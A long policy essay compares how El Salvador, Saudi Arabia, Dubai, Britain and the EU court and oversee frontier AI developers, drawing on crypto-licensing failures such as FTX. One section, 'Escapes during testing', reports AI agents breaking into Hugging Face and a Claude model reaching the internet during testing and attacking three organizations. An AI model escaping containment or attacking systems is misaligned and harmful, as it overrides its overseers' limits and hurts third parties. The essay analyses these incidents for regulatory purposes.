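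Neither argument applies to an individual American state, since export controls don't stop a company from moving from California to Texas. The arguments also don't apply to a host country abroad. A developer that hasn't yet built anything in Portugal can credibly threaten to build in Finland instead, and the US government has no reason to object.

The host country gains bargaining power once a developer's data center is running, because the developer can't take the building or the grid connection abroad. But this advantage doesn't last long. Chips and servers make up most of the cost of an AI data center, and owners replace them every three to six years, so the developer can ask for better terms before each new purchase.

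A host that can provide power quickly is in a much stronger position than most crypto hubs were. By Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figures, even a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $178 million. If a host can open a site three months sooner than its rivals and asks for safety checks that cost $10 million, a developer that threatens to leave over the checks is probably bluffing or has something to hide. A host that has only light rules to offer can't insist on the checks in the same way, because it would lose its only attraction.

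### Does hosting give a country leverage?

Leicht thinks that allied democracies should pursue a share of American developers' business, and that having this share would give them leverage in three ways. They could threaten to shut down data centers on their soil. They could hold a developer to its contracts, because it would have assets there to lose. And they could tax some of its profits as AI takes over work whose wages are now subject to income tax.

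His example of a shutdown is a group of countries taking offline 10% of the world's inference capacity, the computers that run finished models for users. Prices would jump everywhere. The owner of a 100-megawatt site would lose nearly $200 million a month in revenue, so the threat would give the countries some leverage. But the whole EU has less than 5% of high-performance AI computing power, and a single small country has far less. A country that carried out the threat would also lose its own access and deter future investors.

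The contract argument is better, since courts can punish a company more easily if it has property in the country for them to seize. But the argument was weaker after June 2026 than when Leicht made it. A developer under a US order would break American law by keeping its promise to the host, and a data center full of chips is of limited use without permission to run the best models on them.

Leicht concedes that the tax revenue might not be impressive, because a host would have to offer large tax breaks. If a government did come to depend on one developer's taxes, it would be reluctant to fine the developer or close its site, much as The Bahamas would have been with FTX. In its first month at full capacity, a 100-megawatt data center would earn more than three times the planned cost of FTX's headquarters. The operator would keep most of that money, but the project would still be important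 in a small country's politics.

Leicht's own plan begins by letting developers train on copyrighted and personal data at least as freely as in the US, relaxing planning rules and matching American tax rates. He doesn't propose exemptions from safety testing. But when a government has spent money and political capital to attract one company, that company knows the government has a reason to overlook its faults.

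Dependence on one site is dangerous even if the developer behaves well. Iran's military has publicly threatened AI infrastructure in the Gulf, including OpenAI's data center in the UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of war insurance there rose nineteen-fold after fighting broke out, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. They estimate that a long war would drop the UAE from first to sixth among the ten countries they rank. A host that relied on one large site for its hospitals and tax offices also could not easily order that site to close after a safety failure.

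Most hosts also depend on American chips, and buying from several US companies doesn't remove the risk, because the US government licenses them all. Leicht recognizes this, and wants allies to work closely with Washington and let it limit what technology moves abroad. Hosts would then have some leverage over a developer, but only as long as the US government allowed it.

Leverage over AI developers is most plausible for a group of countries that hosts several of them, could do without any one, and shares the tax revenue. A small country that hosts one famous developer has much less leverage. It can inspect the developer's building and threaten to cut off the power, but the developer's departure would hurt the country far more than it would hurt the developer.

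## El Salvador, Saudi Arabia and Dubai: rules written to attract AI

El Salvador, Saudi Arabia and Dubai have written rules to attract AI companies. El Salvador shields registered developers from some lawsuits, Saudi Arabia has proposed letting data centers in the country operate under foreign law, and Dubai awards companies a seal they can display on their websites. A company can develop AI without any of these, so they are weaker than a crypto exchange's license. But each involves some official approval, which raises the same questions as a crypto license: who can get it, what officials check, what the holder gains, and who can take it away.

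### El Salvador's registry

El Salvador's legislature passed its AI law, Decree 234, in February 2025 on the initiative of President Nayib Bukele. The Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador's *Ley de Fomento a Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías* (2025) aims to promote technological progress and economic growth and to build public trust in AI. It also promises adequate protections for companies that want to work in the field. The U.S. Commerce Department's *El Salvador Country Commercial Guide* describes a wider government plan to make the country a technology hub for Central America.

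The decree created a National Artificial Intelligence Agency (ANIA) and a national registry of AI projects. Any person or company working on AI, Salvadoran or foreign, can apply to join the registry, and ANIA's director decides whether to admit them. Researchers who use only public data or their own, and whose projects are not for commercial or public use, need only register to get the law's protections. Other applicants must also comply with any technical rules that apply to them. Companies that use AI commercially must tell users when AI made or influenced a decision, explain how, and let them appeal to a human.

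Registered developers get these protections, among others:

| Protection | Condition in the decree (translated) |
|---|---|
| No liability for research, experiments or tests | No commercial deployment and no direct interference with users' rights |
| No liability for other people's misuse of their tools | The developer demonstrates "reasonable efforts" to meet "the established standards of safety, ethics and operation" |
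| No liability for the use of exported AI outside El Salvador | Compliance with Salvadoran export law and relevant international agreements |
| Courts should avoid orders that limit the use of publicly available data | Respect for intellectual property, privacy and other law |

A July 2025 amendment, Decree 363, left these conditions unchanged, but lawyers' summaries are imprecise about them. Benítez Nassar, in *El Salvador will promote Artificial Intelligence with a new law*, lists the exemption for misuse but omits the requirement of reasonable efforts. Ravia and Hammer (2025), in *El Salvador Is the First Latin American Country to Regulate AI*, include that requirement but describe a single exemption for misuse by third parties abroad.

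The decree has two exemptions, and the one for use abroad is more generous. To be exempt when someone misuses a model inside El Salvador, the developer must show it made reasonable efforts at safety. The exemption for exported AI covers every kind of use, and its specific condition is compliance with export rules, which may have nothing to do with safety. Foreigners therefore get less protection than Salvadorans, much as foreign customers did under many crypto licenses.

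But a Salvadoran law can't stop a Spanish court from hearing a Spanish victim's claim. The exemption matters most when a victim has to sue in El Salvador, perhaps because the developer keeps its money there.

### What ANIA may ask a developer

The Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (ANIA) published its implementing rules, *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías* (2025), in the official gazette on August 25, 2025, according to PwC's *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnología*. This was about 11 weeks after the decree's deadline.

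The rules require organizations to register if they let AI decide important matters such as medical treatment, loans, hiring or school admissions. A bank that relies on a model to approve loans must also assess the risks to applicants, test for bias, and either get a certificate from an outside body or join a supervised testing program.

The company that built the bank's model does not have to register. The rules exempt suppliers of general-purpose models, as well as systems still in training, unless the company itself uses AI for one of the listed decisions. The exemption makes sense if the main danger is an unfair loan decision, because the bank knows how it uses the model, but much less sense for a model that could help someone attack a power grid. A frontier developer could train such a model in El Salvador without registering, then register voluntarily if it wanted protection from lawsuits.

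Voluntary registrants can apparently certify their own compliance and review it once a year. The rules list what compulsory applicants must submit, including a summary of their controls, but there is no such list for voluntary applicants.

ANIA may ask registered companies for evidence, but its checks focus on confirming that controls exist and leave out detailed technical review. It may request only general descriptions, statistics, performance figures, digital fingerprints of datasets and statements of compliance. It may not demand model weights, source code, raw training data or internal research processes, or order outside audits of them. The stated reason is to protect intellectual property. Developers also have good reason to worry about officials copying their weights, since a leak could let others misuse a dangerous model. But these limits give ANIA less power than the Bahamian commission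 had over FTX Digital Markets. If a developer claimed to have tested its model for dangerous abilities, ANIA might have to accept the claim without verifying it.

A company certified under a recognized international standard is presumed to comply. One of these standards, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organization manages AI. A company can have orderly procedures and still release a dangerous model, so the certificate is weak evidence that any particular system is safe.

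The rules define a developer's "reasonable efforts" as proportionate and commercially viable measures that a prudent company would take, given its size and resources. A ten-person start-up therefore has to do less than a large developer, even if its model is just as dangerous.

This could make the registry most attractive to the developers that expect the most misuse claims. Suppose two developers would each have to spend $1 million a year on procedures and certificates to qualify. One expects $200,000 a year in misuse claims and the other expects $20 million. If courts accept the same paperwork from both, registration leaves the first developer $800,000 a year worse off and the second $19 million better off. Strict judges could prevent this, because the developer has to prove its efforts and the limits on what ANIA may demand don't bind courts, but they would see a case only after the harm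 had occurred.

### Leaving the Salvadoran registry

Neither the decree nor the rules has a procedure for removing a company from the registry. When ANIA finds a violation, it normally starts by giving the company guidance and at least 60 days to fix the problem. It then sends a formal notice with an offer of technical help, followed by an order to comply. It refers only serious and repeated violations to other authorities. It can skip these steps if there is a clear and imminent risk of serious harm.

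Companies in the testing program get even more time. To enter, they need a letter of intent, a basic plan for reducing risks and a promise to share what they learn. Participation lasts 12 months and can be renewed once. It also satisfies the compliance requirements for another year afterward if the system doesn't change materially. A company could therefore count as compliant for three years on fairly little evidence.

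The decree's best safeguard is that it protects only companies that follow the applicable rules. A judge could refuse protection to a registered company that had broken them, even if ANIA had never noticed the violation.

ANIA also has a conflict of interest because it both leads the promotion of AI and supervises it. Its independence is limited. The July 2025 amendment gave it legal autonomy and its own assets, but it still deals with the executive "through the Presidency of the Republic" and submits its budget there. The president appoints its director and can dismiss them for listed causes. The amendment also lets ANIA accept private donations and does not exclude companies on its registry. If a large registrant became a donor, ANIA would have the same problem as TRUSTe, which had little reason to offend the websites that paid for its seal.

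It is unclear who has registered. Morrison Foerster found that ANIA was operating by August 2026 but had no website, only social media accounts. A foreign customer would struggle to verify a company's claim to be registered in El Salvador.

### Saudi Arabia's data embassies

Saudi Arabia's offer concerns data centers. In April 2025 its Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST) published a draft Global AI Hub Law for a month of public comment. CST (2025) said the law would attract investment in data centers and AI, and support the kingdom's position as a global digital hub. According to O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, the draft mentions AI only in its title. It would create "data embassies", data centers in one country that operate under another country's law. In 2017 Estonia agreed to set one up in Luxembourg for copies of government records.

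Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains the commercial appeal. Many countries restrict where companies may send personal data, and a Saudi site under a company's home law might make it easier to comply. The draft has three types of hub:

- A private hub holds a foreign government's own data and systems. That government runs it under an agreement with Saudi Arabia and has immunities like those of an embassy.
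- An extended hub belongs to a company that uses it for itself or its subscribers. It also needs an agreement between the two countries, and the foreign government has to guarantee that the company follows the law.
- A virtual hub belongs to a Saudi-incorporated provider that rents space to customers. Each customer's content comes under the law of its home country, if the Saudi authorities have approved that country. The two governments don't necessarily need a treaty.

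An AI developer that rents machines would probably use a virtual hub. Customer content includes software and data, so the term should cover a model's weights.

Suppose a developer from country A runs a model in one of these hubs, and someone uses it to shut down hospitals in country B. For the private and extended hubs, assume that country A also signed the agreement with Saudi Arabia. The table is based on the summaries by O'Connell and in Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025), and on the wording quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*.

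| Type of hub | Who could inspect it | Who could stop the model | Where the hospitals could claim under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Country A; Saudi officials only in an emergency such as a fire | Country A, or the Saudi cabinet by ending the agreement | Probably country A's courts, though a government may have immunity |
| Extended | Country A, probably with the same emergency exception | Country A, or the Saudi cabinet by ending the agreement | Probably country A's courts |
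| Virtual | Country A's authorities, by issuing orders that Saudi officials help enforce | Country A, or Saudi authorities if hosting the content could harm a state | Country A's courts, which have exclusive jurisdiction over the content |

The draft gives no role to country B, where the harm happened. Country B's courts could still hear a case under their own law, but the evidence would be in Saudi Arabia under country A's control. Country B's investigators would probably need help from both governments to get the model's logs.

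The strongest safeguard, in the virtual hub rules, would let Saudi authorities "take action" if they reasonably considered that hosting the content could be "a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state". That might well cover an attack on country B's hospitals, but it might not cover a model that helped criminals defraud thousands of pensioners, because the wording refers to harm against states and doesn't mention private people. Saudi officials would also have to learn of the danger first, and the draft doesn't require anyone to test a model before running it.

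Ending a virtual hub's approval would be a slow remedy, because the hub would keep its legal privileges for at least 120 days so that customers could move their data. A developer could use that time to move the model elsewhere.

Letting the developer's home country supply the law also invites regulatory arbitrage. A customer's home can be its place of incorporation, so a developer could set up a company in a country with no AI law and operate in Riyadh under that country's law. The Saudi authorities could block this by refusing to approve the country, but a government trying to fill its data centers has a reason to approve as many countries as it can. The authorities would also have to review each virtual hub, and a new authority would keep a register of hubs and monitor them for compliance with international standards on security, privacy and lawful conduct.

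The same mechanism could bring in strict rules as well as lax ones. Nils Rauer, a German lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, thinks it could let the EU's data rules and AI Act apply inside a Saudi hub. For a European developer, that would be better than moving to a country where European officials had no help from local authorities. Much depends on whether home-country officials would actually supervise a hub thousands of miles away.

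These questions are hypothetical for now. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* describes the law as a draft that would not regulate AI models even if enacted. There appear to be no later reports that it has been enacted.

Saudi Arabia has continued to court AI companies without passing the draft. In July 2026, its data and AI authority launched a national framework to guide public and private bodies in managing AI risks (Arab News, *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption*, 2026). By September, the country was offering AI companies computing capacity, capital and access to its market (Arab News, *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access*, 2026). A country with that much to offer could add safety conditions to the draft before passing it and still attract companies.

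### What Dubai's AI Seal measures

Dubai launched its AI Seal in April 2025. The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, part of a government foundation, awards it free of charge to AI businesses that operate legally in the emirate. Each holder gets a serial number, which buyers can check online, and a tier (E, D, C, B, A or S).

The tiers "reflect the level of economic contribution", according to the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence's *Dubai AI Seal* (2025), and S is for companies with the most impact on Dubai's AI economy. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Finance Calls on Government Entities to Contract AI-Certified Suppliers* lists what the assessors consider: a company's activities and services, number of AI specialists, current and planned projects, and partnerships. None of these criteria concerns how a company tests its models, protects users' data or responds to accidents.

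A crypto seal with these criteria would have ranked FTX very highly in early 2022, when it was hiring and planning a headquarters in Nassau.

The Seal has a sensible purpose, which is to help Dubai's AI industry grow faster and to protect buyers from "AI washing", the practice of selling ordinary software or human labor as AI. The National's *Dubai Finance Department urges government agencies to use companies with AI seals* (2025) gives the example of a US start-up whose shopping app allegedly relied on workers in the Philippines and Romania. If assessors reject such companies more often than they reject real AI suppliers, the Seal is good evidence that its holder supplies AI.

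Officials and companies that hold the Seal treat it as evidence of much more. Khalfan Belhoul, who heads the foundation, said that using the Seal in government contracts would help systems meet "the highest standards of quality, security, and technical governance". Companies may display it on their websites and in promotional material. The telecoms group e&, which, like IBM, received one of the first Tier S seals, said it "validates the rigorous AI standards we uphold". The head of InnovaSense, a smaller company, called it "the gold standard for ethical and human-centric AI". The government's Dubai Media Office published both statements in its press release *‘Dubai AI Seal’ Sets Industry Standard for Trusted AI*. Even the law firm Baker McKenzie, in *United Arab Emirates*, described the Seal's aim as a network of companies deemed reliable, secure and trustworthy.

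This is the "halo effect" that worried ESMA in crypto. A hospital that chose a Tier S supplier for its safety would be relying on a measure of the supplier's importance to Dubai's economy. The tiers could be loosely related to safety, since large companies may well have better security teams than small ones, but nobody has to check whether they are.

The Seal also works somewhat like a license. In October 2025 Dubai's finance department urged government bodies to give AI contracts only to holders. A year later, *Is your Dubai AI business certified?* (Nayeem, 2026) still advised businesses that the Seal opens the way to government contracts and boosts credibility. Companies that want public-sector work therefore have a strong reason to apply, though 325 had already applied by May 2025, before the department's recommendation.

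Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at the Middle East Institute in Washington, supports the idea but told The National that certification could become "a box-ticking exercise". That would make the Seal worse at catching fake AI companies. Applying the criteria carefully would fix this problem, but they still would not cover safety.

It is also unclear how a company could lose the Seal. The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence explains on its website how to apply, but not when it would withdraw a seal or lower a company's tier. Its executive director has described the program as part of a broader effort to attract leading technology companies, so withdrawing a seal from a well-known company would be awkward.

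### No known failure so far

No failure comparable to FTX has come to light under any of these regimes, but that is weak evidence of their safety because they are so new. Saudi Arabia's law is not in force, El Salvador's implementing rules took effect only in September 2025, and Dubai's Seal is less than two years old. FTX collapsed 14 months after The Bahamas registered its subsidiary, but Zondacrypto held its Estonian license for more than five years before it failed.

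Failures may also be harder to notice in AI than in crypto. When an exchange runs out of money, thousands of customers complain at once. If criminals used a registered developer's model to write malicious software, the victims might never learn which model the criminals had used, let alone which government had registered the developer.

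## Britain and the European Union: testing AI developers without licensing them

Neither Britain nor the EU licenses frontier developers. A company can open a lab in London or sell a chatbot in Germany without first getting official approval for its models. Britain asks developers to let government scientists test their models, while the EU imposes legal duties on developers and can fine them for violations.

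### London's offer to Anthropic

In April 2026, staff at Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) were drafting proposals to expand Anthropic's presence in London, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. The US Defense Department had recently blacklisted the company, and British officials saw an opportunity. The proposals ranged from a bigger office to a dual listing, in which Anthropic would sell its shares in London as well as New York. The prime minister's office supported the work, and officials planned to present the proposals to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, when he visited in late May. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, had also written to Amodei, promising a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment".

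Britain reportedly offered staff, customers and investors, and its offer would not have relaxed any safety rule. These benefits are as valuable to a careful developer as to a careless one, so adverse selection is a smaller worry here than it was with Estonia's crypto licenses.

Anthropic already had about 200 employees in Britain. OpenAI had committed in February to expanding in London, according to Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London*, and planned to make the city its largest research hub outside the US. By June both companies were taking record amounts of office space, and the boom was squeezing local start-ups, according to *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026). There is no sign yet that Anthropic will list in London.

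Britain's efforts to attract Anthropic gave it no special access to the company's models. When the US restricted exports of Mythos and Fable on June 12, White House officials signaled there was "zero chance" of a British exemption, according to *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026).

### What the AI Security Institute can do

DSIT also housed the UK AI Security Institute, the public body that tests frontier models. The government set it up in 2023, and it now has more than a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech by the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026). Developers give its staff early access to a model, and the staff test it for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and look for ways around its safety controls.

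No law requires a developer to take part in the institute's tests. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November 2026, listed ten gaps in British AI policy, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of a power to stop a dangerous one. If the institute found that a new model could help someone build a weapon, it could warn the developer and ministers, but it could not delay the release.

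Voluntary testing has some advantages. A developer may be more open with a tester who can't fine it, and it gets free work from specialists who may find flaws its own staff missed. The institute could also start work in 2023, without waiting for parliament to define a frontier model. And since it issues no licenses, no company can claim to hold one. (A developer can still mention in its publicity that the British government tested its model, which some customers will take to mean that the model passed.)

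In April 2026, though, DSIT was trying to attract Anthropic's investment while also overseeing the institute that tested its models and working with the company on public services, a partnership that Anthropic describes on its website. If the institute had found a serious flaw in a Claude model a week before Amodei's visit, officials elsewhere in the department would have had good reason to hope that it published the finding late and quietly. There is no evidence that anyone pressed the institute to do this, but The Bahamas had a similar conflict of interest over FTX.

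Personal ties add to the worry. Rishi Sunak, whose government created the institute, became a senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025.

The government has since reorganized. Narayan now sits in the cabinet, and his October speech came from the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Cabinet Office released *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) jointly with the institute and other bodies, and on November 29 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. This suggests that the institute can now reach the top of government without going through a department in charge of attracting investment. That access helps less if the prime minister's office supports courting developers, as it did in April.

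### Access stops for a month

*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on September 9 that Anthropic had declined to give the institute its latest model. People in Britain feared that only the US government would get to review frontier AI. Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US officials had tested them, which is probably why Anthropic declined.

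According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. A senior official also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic appears to have complied, offering its Mythos 5.1 model only to a group of US organizations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had twice within a month not submitted a model.

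The White House then reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Straits Times article citing the Telegraph, reported that American developers could again share models with Britain before release. Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that, when asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

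Britain lost access even though it had not quarreled with Anthropic. The company had just been through an 18-day export ban and had much more to fear from the US government than from the British government. A British law requiring access would have given Anthropic a reason to resist the request, or at least to ask the two governments to settle the matter. The law would not have guaranteed access, because the US can forbid the export of a model.

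The institute and a developer have not yet had a direct dispute, which would be a different test. The institute has reported unflattering findings about both companies' AI agents, and both are still expected to keep sharing models, which is mildly encouraging. But a developer can react to criticism without openly refusing access. It could deliver its next model three days before release, or withhold the version with its safety controls removed. The institute would have to accept this or go without. A minister hoping for a stock market listing would find it hard to complain in public.

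The September episode also made the institute's silence harder to interpret. For two weeks, nobody outside could tell whether Anthropic was hiding a bad result or doing what Washington had asked. Careful customers could treat a missing British test as a warning if developers withheld only the models they expected to do badly. A public notice listing which models the institute had requested and which it had received would have removed most of the confusion.

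### Britain's missing AI law

The British government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation for the developers of the most powerful models, but more than two years later there is no such law. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that ministers were still struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Narayan said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", which leaves open whether it thinks a frontier AI law is necessary.

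Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the House of Lords want emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. Britain could use such powers to close a data center in Wales or block a service for British users, but not to switch off a model running in Texas.

On October 19 the government took a smaller step, tabling an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would help it find out how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Consultation and secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an act) would follow.

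In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes the same clause as much broader, giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make them test their own models and sanction those that refuse. A developer could come under the law as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith objects that the government introduced the clause so late that parliament would probably have only one day to examine it.

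Her complaint about scrutiny is fair, but the clause would fix a weakness by reaching a developer through its British customers, even if its headquarters are elsewhere. Ministers would still need another power to demand tests for risks that involve no cyber incident, such as a model helping a novice make a toxin.

Smith also argues that regulatory friction keeps new models from British users. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. But Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so such a law can't have caused the 7%. The extra four percentage points in the EU are a better starting point for estimating how much the AI Act reduces users' access to new models, though they would also include the effects of privacy and competition law.

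DSIT has meanwhile proposed loosening rules for some AI products. Its "AI Growth Lab", announced in October 2025, would run regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which companies test products under modified rules. Officials might, for example, let a hospital try an AI tool that current rules would block, for a limited time and under set conditions. DSIT named healthcare, professional services, transport and advanced manufacturing as possible first areas.

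This is a reasonable way to learn whether an old rule still makes sense, provided officials record the failures as carefully as the successes. It does little to test frontier models, because a trial in one hospital can't show what else the underlying model can do. The government would also need to stop companies advertising a place in the trial as proof that a product is safe. "In-principle approval" caused much the same confusion in Singapore.

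### One supervisor for the largest models

Under MiCA, a crypto exchange picks a home country in the EU, and that country's supervisor licenses it for the whole bloc. The EU chose central supervision for its largest AI models instead. Under the AI Act, the European Commission alone supervises developers of general-purpose models, through its AI Office. A developer has duties because it offers a model in the EU, so moving its headquarters from Dublin to Valletta or San Francisco would not change its duties or its supervisor.

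The Act applies its strictest duties to models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that EU law covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

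A developer of such a model has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require an outside evaluator, so the first evidence about a model usually comes from the company that wants to sell it. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet the duties. Developers can advertise that they have signed the code, but by signing they only promise to follow it.

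These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. No crypto supervisor in a small hub had comparable power over a whole group of companies.

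The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for developers with turnover above €500 million. A company with €20 billion in sales could owe up to €600 million, while a start-up with €10 million in sales could in principle owe €15 million, more than its annual sales. For a large developer, the threat of losing the European market is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

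Under the AI Act, developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model. This avoids a long queue like the one at Singapore's MAS, but the Commission gives up the bargaining power of a supervisor that can withhold approval. It might not examine a model until millions of people already use it.

### Escapes during testing

The first known use of these powers concerns models that caused trouble before a finished product was on sale. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

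Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) broke the news of the Commission's inquiries on October 14. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report from early December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has been formally accused of anything.

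Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies at all. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. The lawyers read this to mean that a developer has no duties under the Act while a model is still in the laboratory, and that ordinary computer-crime and liability law covers what happened in these tests.

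The people who spoke to Bloomberg took the opposing view, that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act's text gives this view some support, because it requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would add very little if the duty began only at release. The Act's exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But lawmakers had planned trials in mind, such as a test of an AI tool in a working clinic, so it is doubtful that an agent's accidental escape counts as such testing.

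Three facts about the incidents could matter as much as the wording:

- **Whether the model was already on sale.** A developer that tests a released model can't easily claim to be doing research before release. The claim is much stronger for a new model, or perhaps for a modified copy.
- **Where the victims were.** The Commission asked whether the agents had hit any organizations based in the EU. The Act's definition of systemic risk concerns effects on the EU market, so an attack on three American firms would be harder to bring under it.
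- **When it happened.** OpenAI disclosed its breach before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. The duties had applied for almost a year by then, but the company could still argue that the new powers don't reach back.

The exemption is useful because researchers need to study dangerous abilities somewhere, and without it a university might need a compliance department before it could train an experimental model. But lawmakers seem to have assumed that a model can do little harm until somebody sells it. That assumption holds for a faulty loan-scoring system, which needs a bank to use it, but not for an agent that can break out of a test and attack a company on its own.

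If the lawyers are right, the AI Act has the same kind of gap as The Bahamas' 2020 law, which covered FTX's local company and missed Alameda. The Commission could examine the product a developer sells, but not the stage when the developer first finds out what the model can do. A developer could also keep its most dangerous model for its own staff and never put it on the market.

### What national governments still decide

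The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most other AI products, including "high-risk" systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices, so companies making these products have some of the choice of regulator that crypto exchanges had.

The EU's AI Act tells member states to provide regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith can't be fined under the Act for violations during the trial, though it must still compensate anyone it harms. Afterwards the national authority gives it a report, which other authorities must take into account in its favor. A country that wants to attract start-ups could therefore run a lenient sandbox and write generous reports, which companies would use elsewhere in Europe. The Act lets authorities suspend a trial if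 they find a serious risk that the company can't reduce, but it doesn't require them to.

A country with weak oversight could also affect the rest of the EU through private assessors. Most high-risk systems need only a check by the company that makes them, but some, such as certain biometric systems and medical devices, need a certificate from an outside assessor approved by a national authority. A company pays for the assessment and can usually choose its assessor, including one in another country. The certificate is valid throughout the EU.

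These assessors have the same incentive to please their customers as Malta's VFA agents and TRUSTe did, and patients in other countries bear most of the risk. But the European Commission can investigate an assessor's competence and have its approval withdrawn, a safeguard that Malta's system lacked. Assessors must also report the certificates they refuse, which makes it harder for a rejected company to apply quietly to another assessor.

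### Authority, expertise and independence

| | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model before release | Only if the developer agrees, and Washington doesn't object | Disputed because of the research exemption |
| Power to stop a model | None for the institute | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it from the EU market |
| Penalty for refusing to cooperate | None | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
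| Technical expertise | More than a hundred specialists, with testing experience since 2023 | The AI Office's staff and any outside experts it appoints |
| Ties to investment promotion | In April 2026 the same department housed the institute and courted Anthropic | The Commission also promotes European AI, but doesn't depend on one company's office |

The EU has more authority, but Britain probably has more expertise, because its institute has tested models for three years and developers have had time to learn what it needs. The AI Office can hire outside experts, but few people understand frontier models, and many of them work for the developers.

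In his October speech, Narayan said that parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until the state appointed four inspectors in 1833. He used this example to argue that institutions matter as much as laws. Britain now has the opposite problem in AI, since it has inspectors but no law that gives them the right to inspect developers.

The Commission's independence is harder to judge. It wants AI companies to build data centers in Europe, its AI Office's tasks include promoting the industry, and it risks American retaliation if it fines American companies. But a new office in Paris or Munich matters much less to the Commission, which is responsible for the whole EU, than Anthropic's expansion does to ministers in London. The Commission also has legal duties that a developer can't negotiate away in exchange for a listing. Its reported plan to investigate two of the industry's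 most prominent companies is some evidence that it will carry out those duties, though opening a case is much easier than ordering a popular model off the market.

Neither arrangement did much about Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic did not give it to the British institute, and it was probably not on the EU market, because only American organizations could use it. An escaped copy could still have attacked a hospital in Britain or the EU.

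## What an examiner can verify about an exchange and about an AI developer

Legal powers help only if an examiner knows what to look for. At a crypto exchange, the examiner mainly needs to check whether the firm controls enough assets to cover everything it owes. FTX and Zondacrypto both failed because they did not control enough. At an AI developer, the examiner has several questions to answer and can rarely settle them with a number.

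### Does the exchange have the coins?

Many exchanges publish a "proof of reserves", which compares the coins in their wallets with what they owe customers. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data. Any change to the data changes the code, and nobody can work backward from the code to the data. A common version has five steps:

1. The exchange picks a moment and lists every customer's balance.
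2. It computes a hash for each customer from the balance and some private account data.
3. It joins the hashes in pairs, adding the balances as it goes, until one hash and one total remain. It publishes both.
4. Each customer receives the few hashes and subtotals needed to repeat the calculation from their own balance up to the published total.
5. The exchange signs a message with the private key of each of its wallets. Anyone can then look up those wallets on the public ledger and add up the coins.

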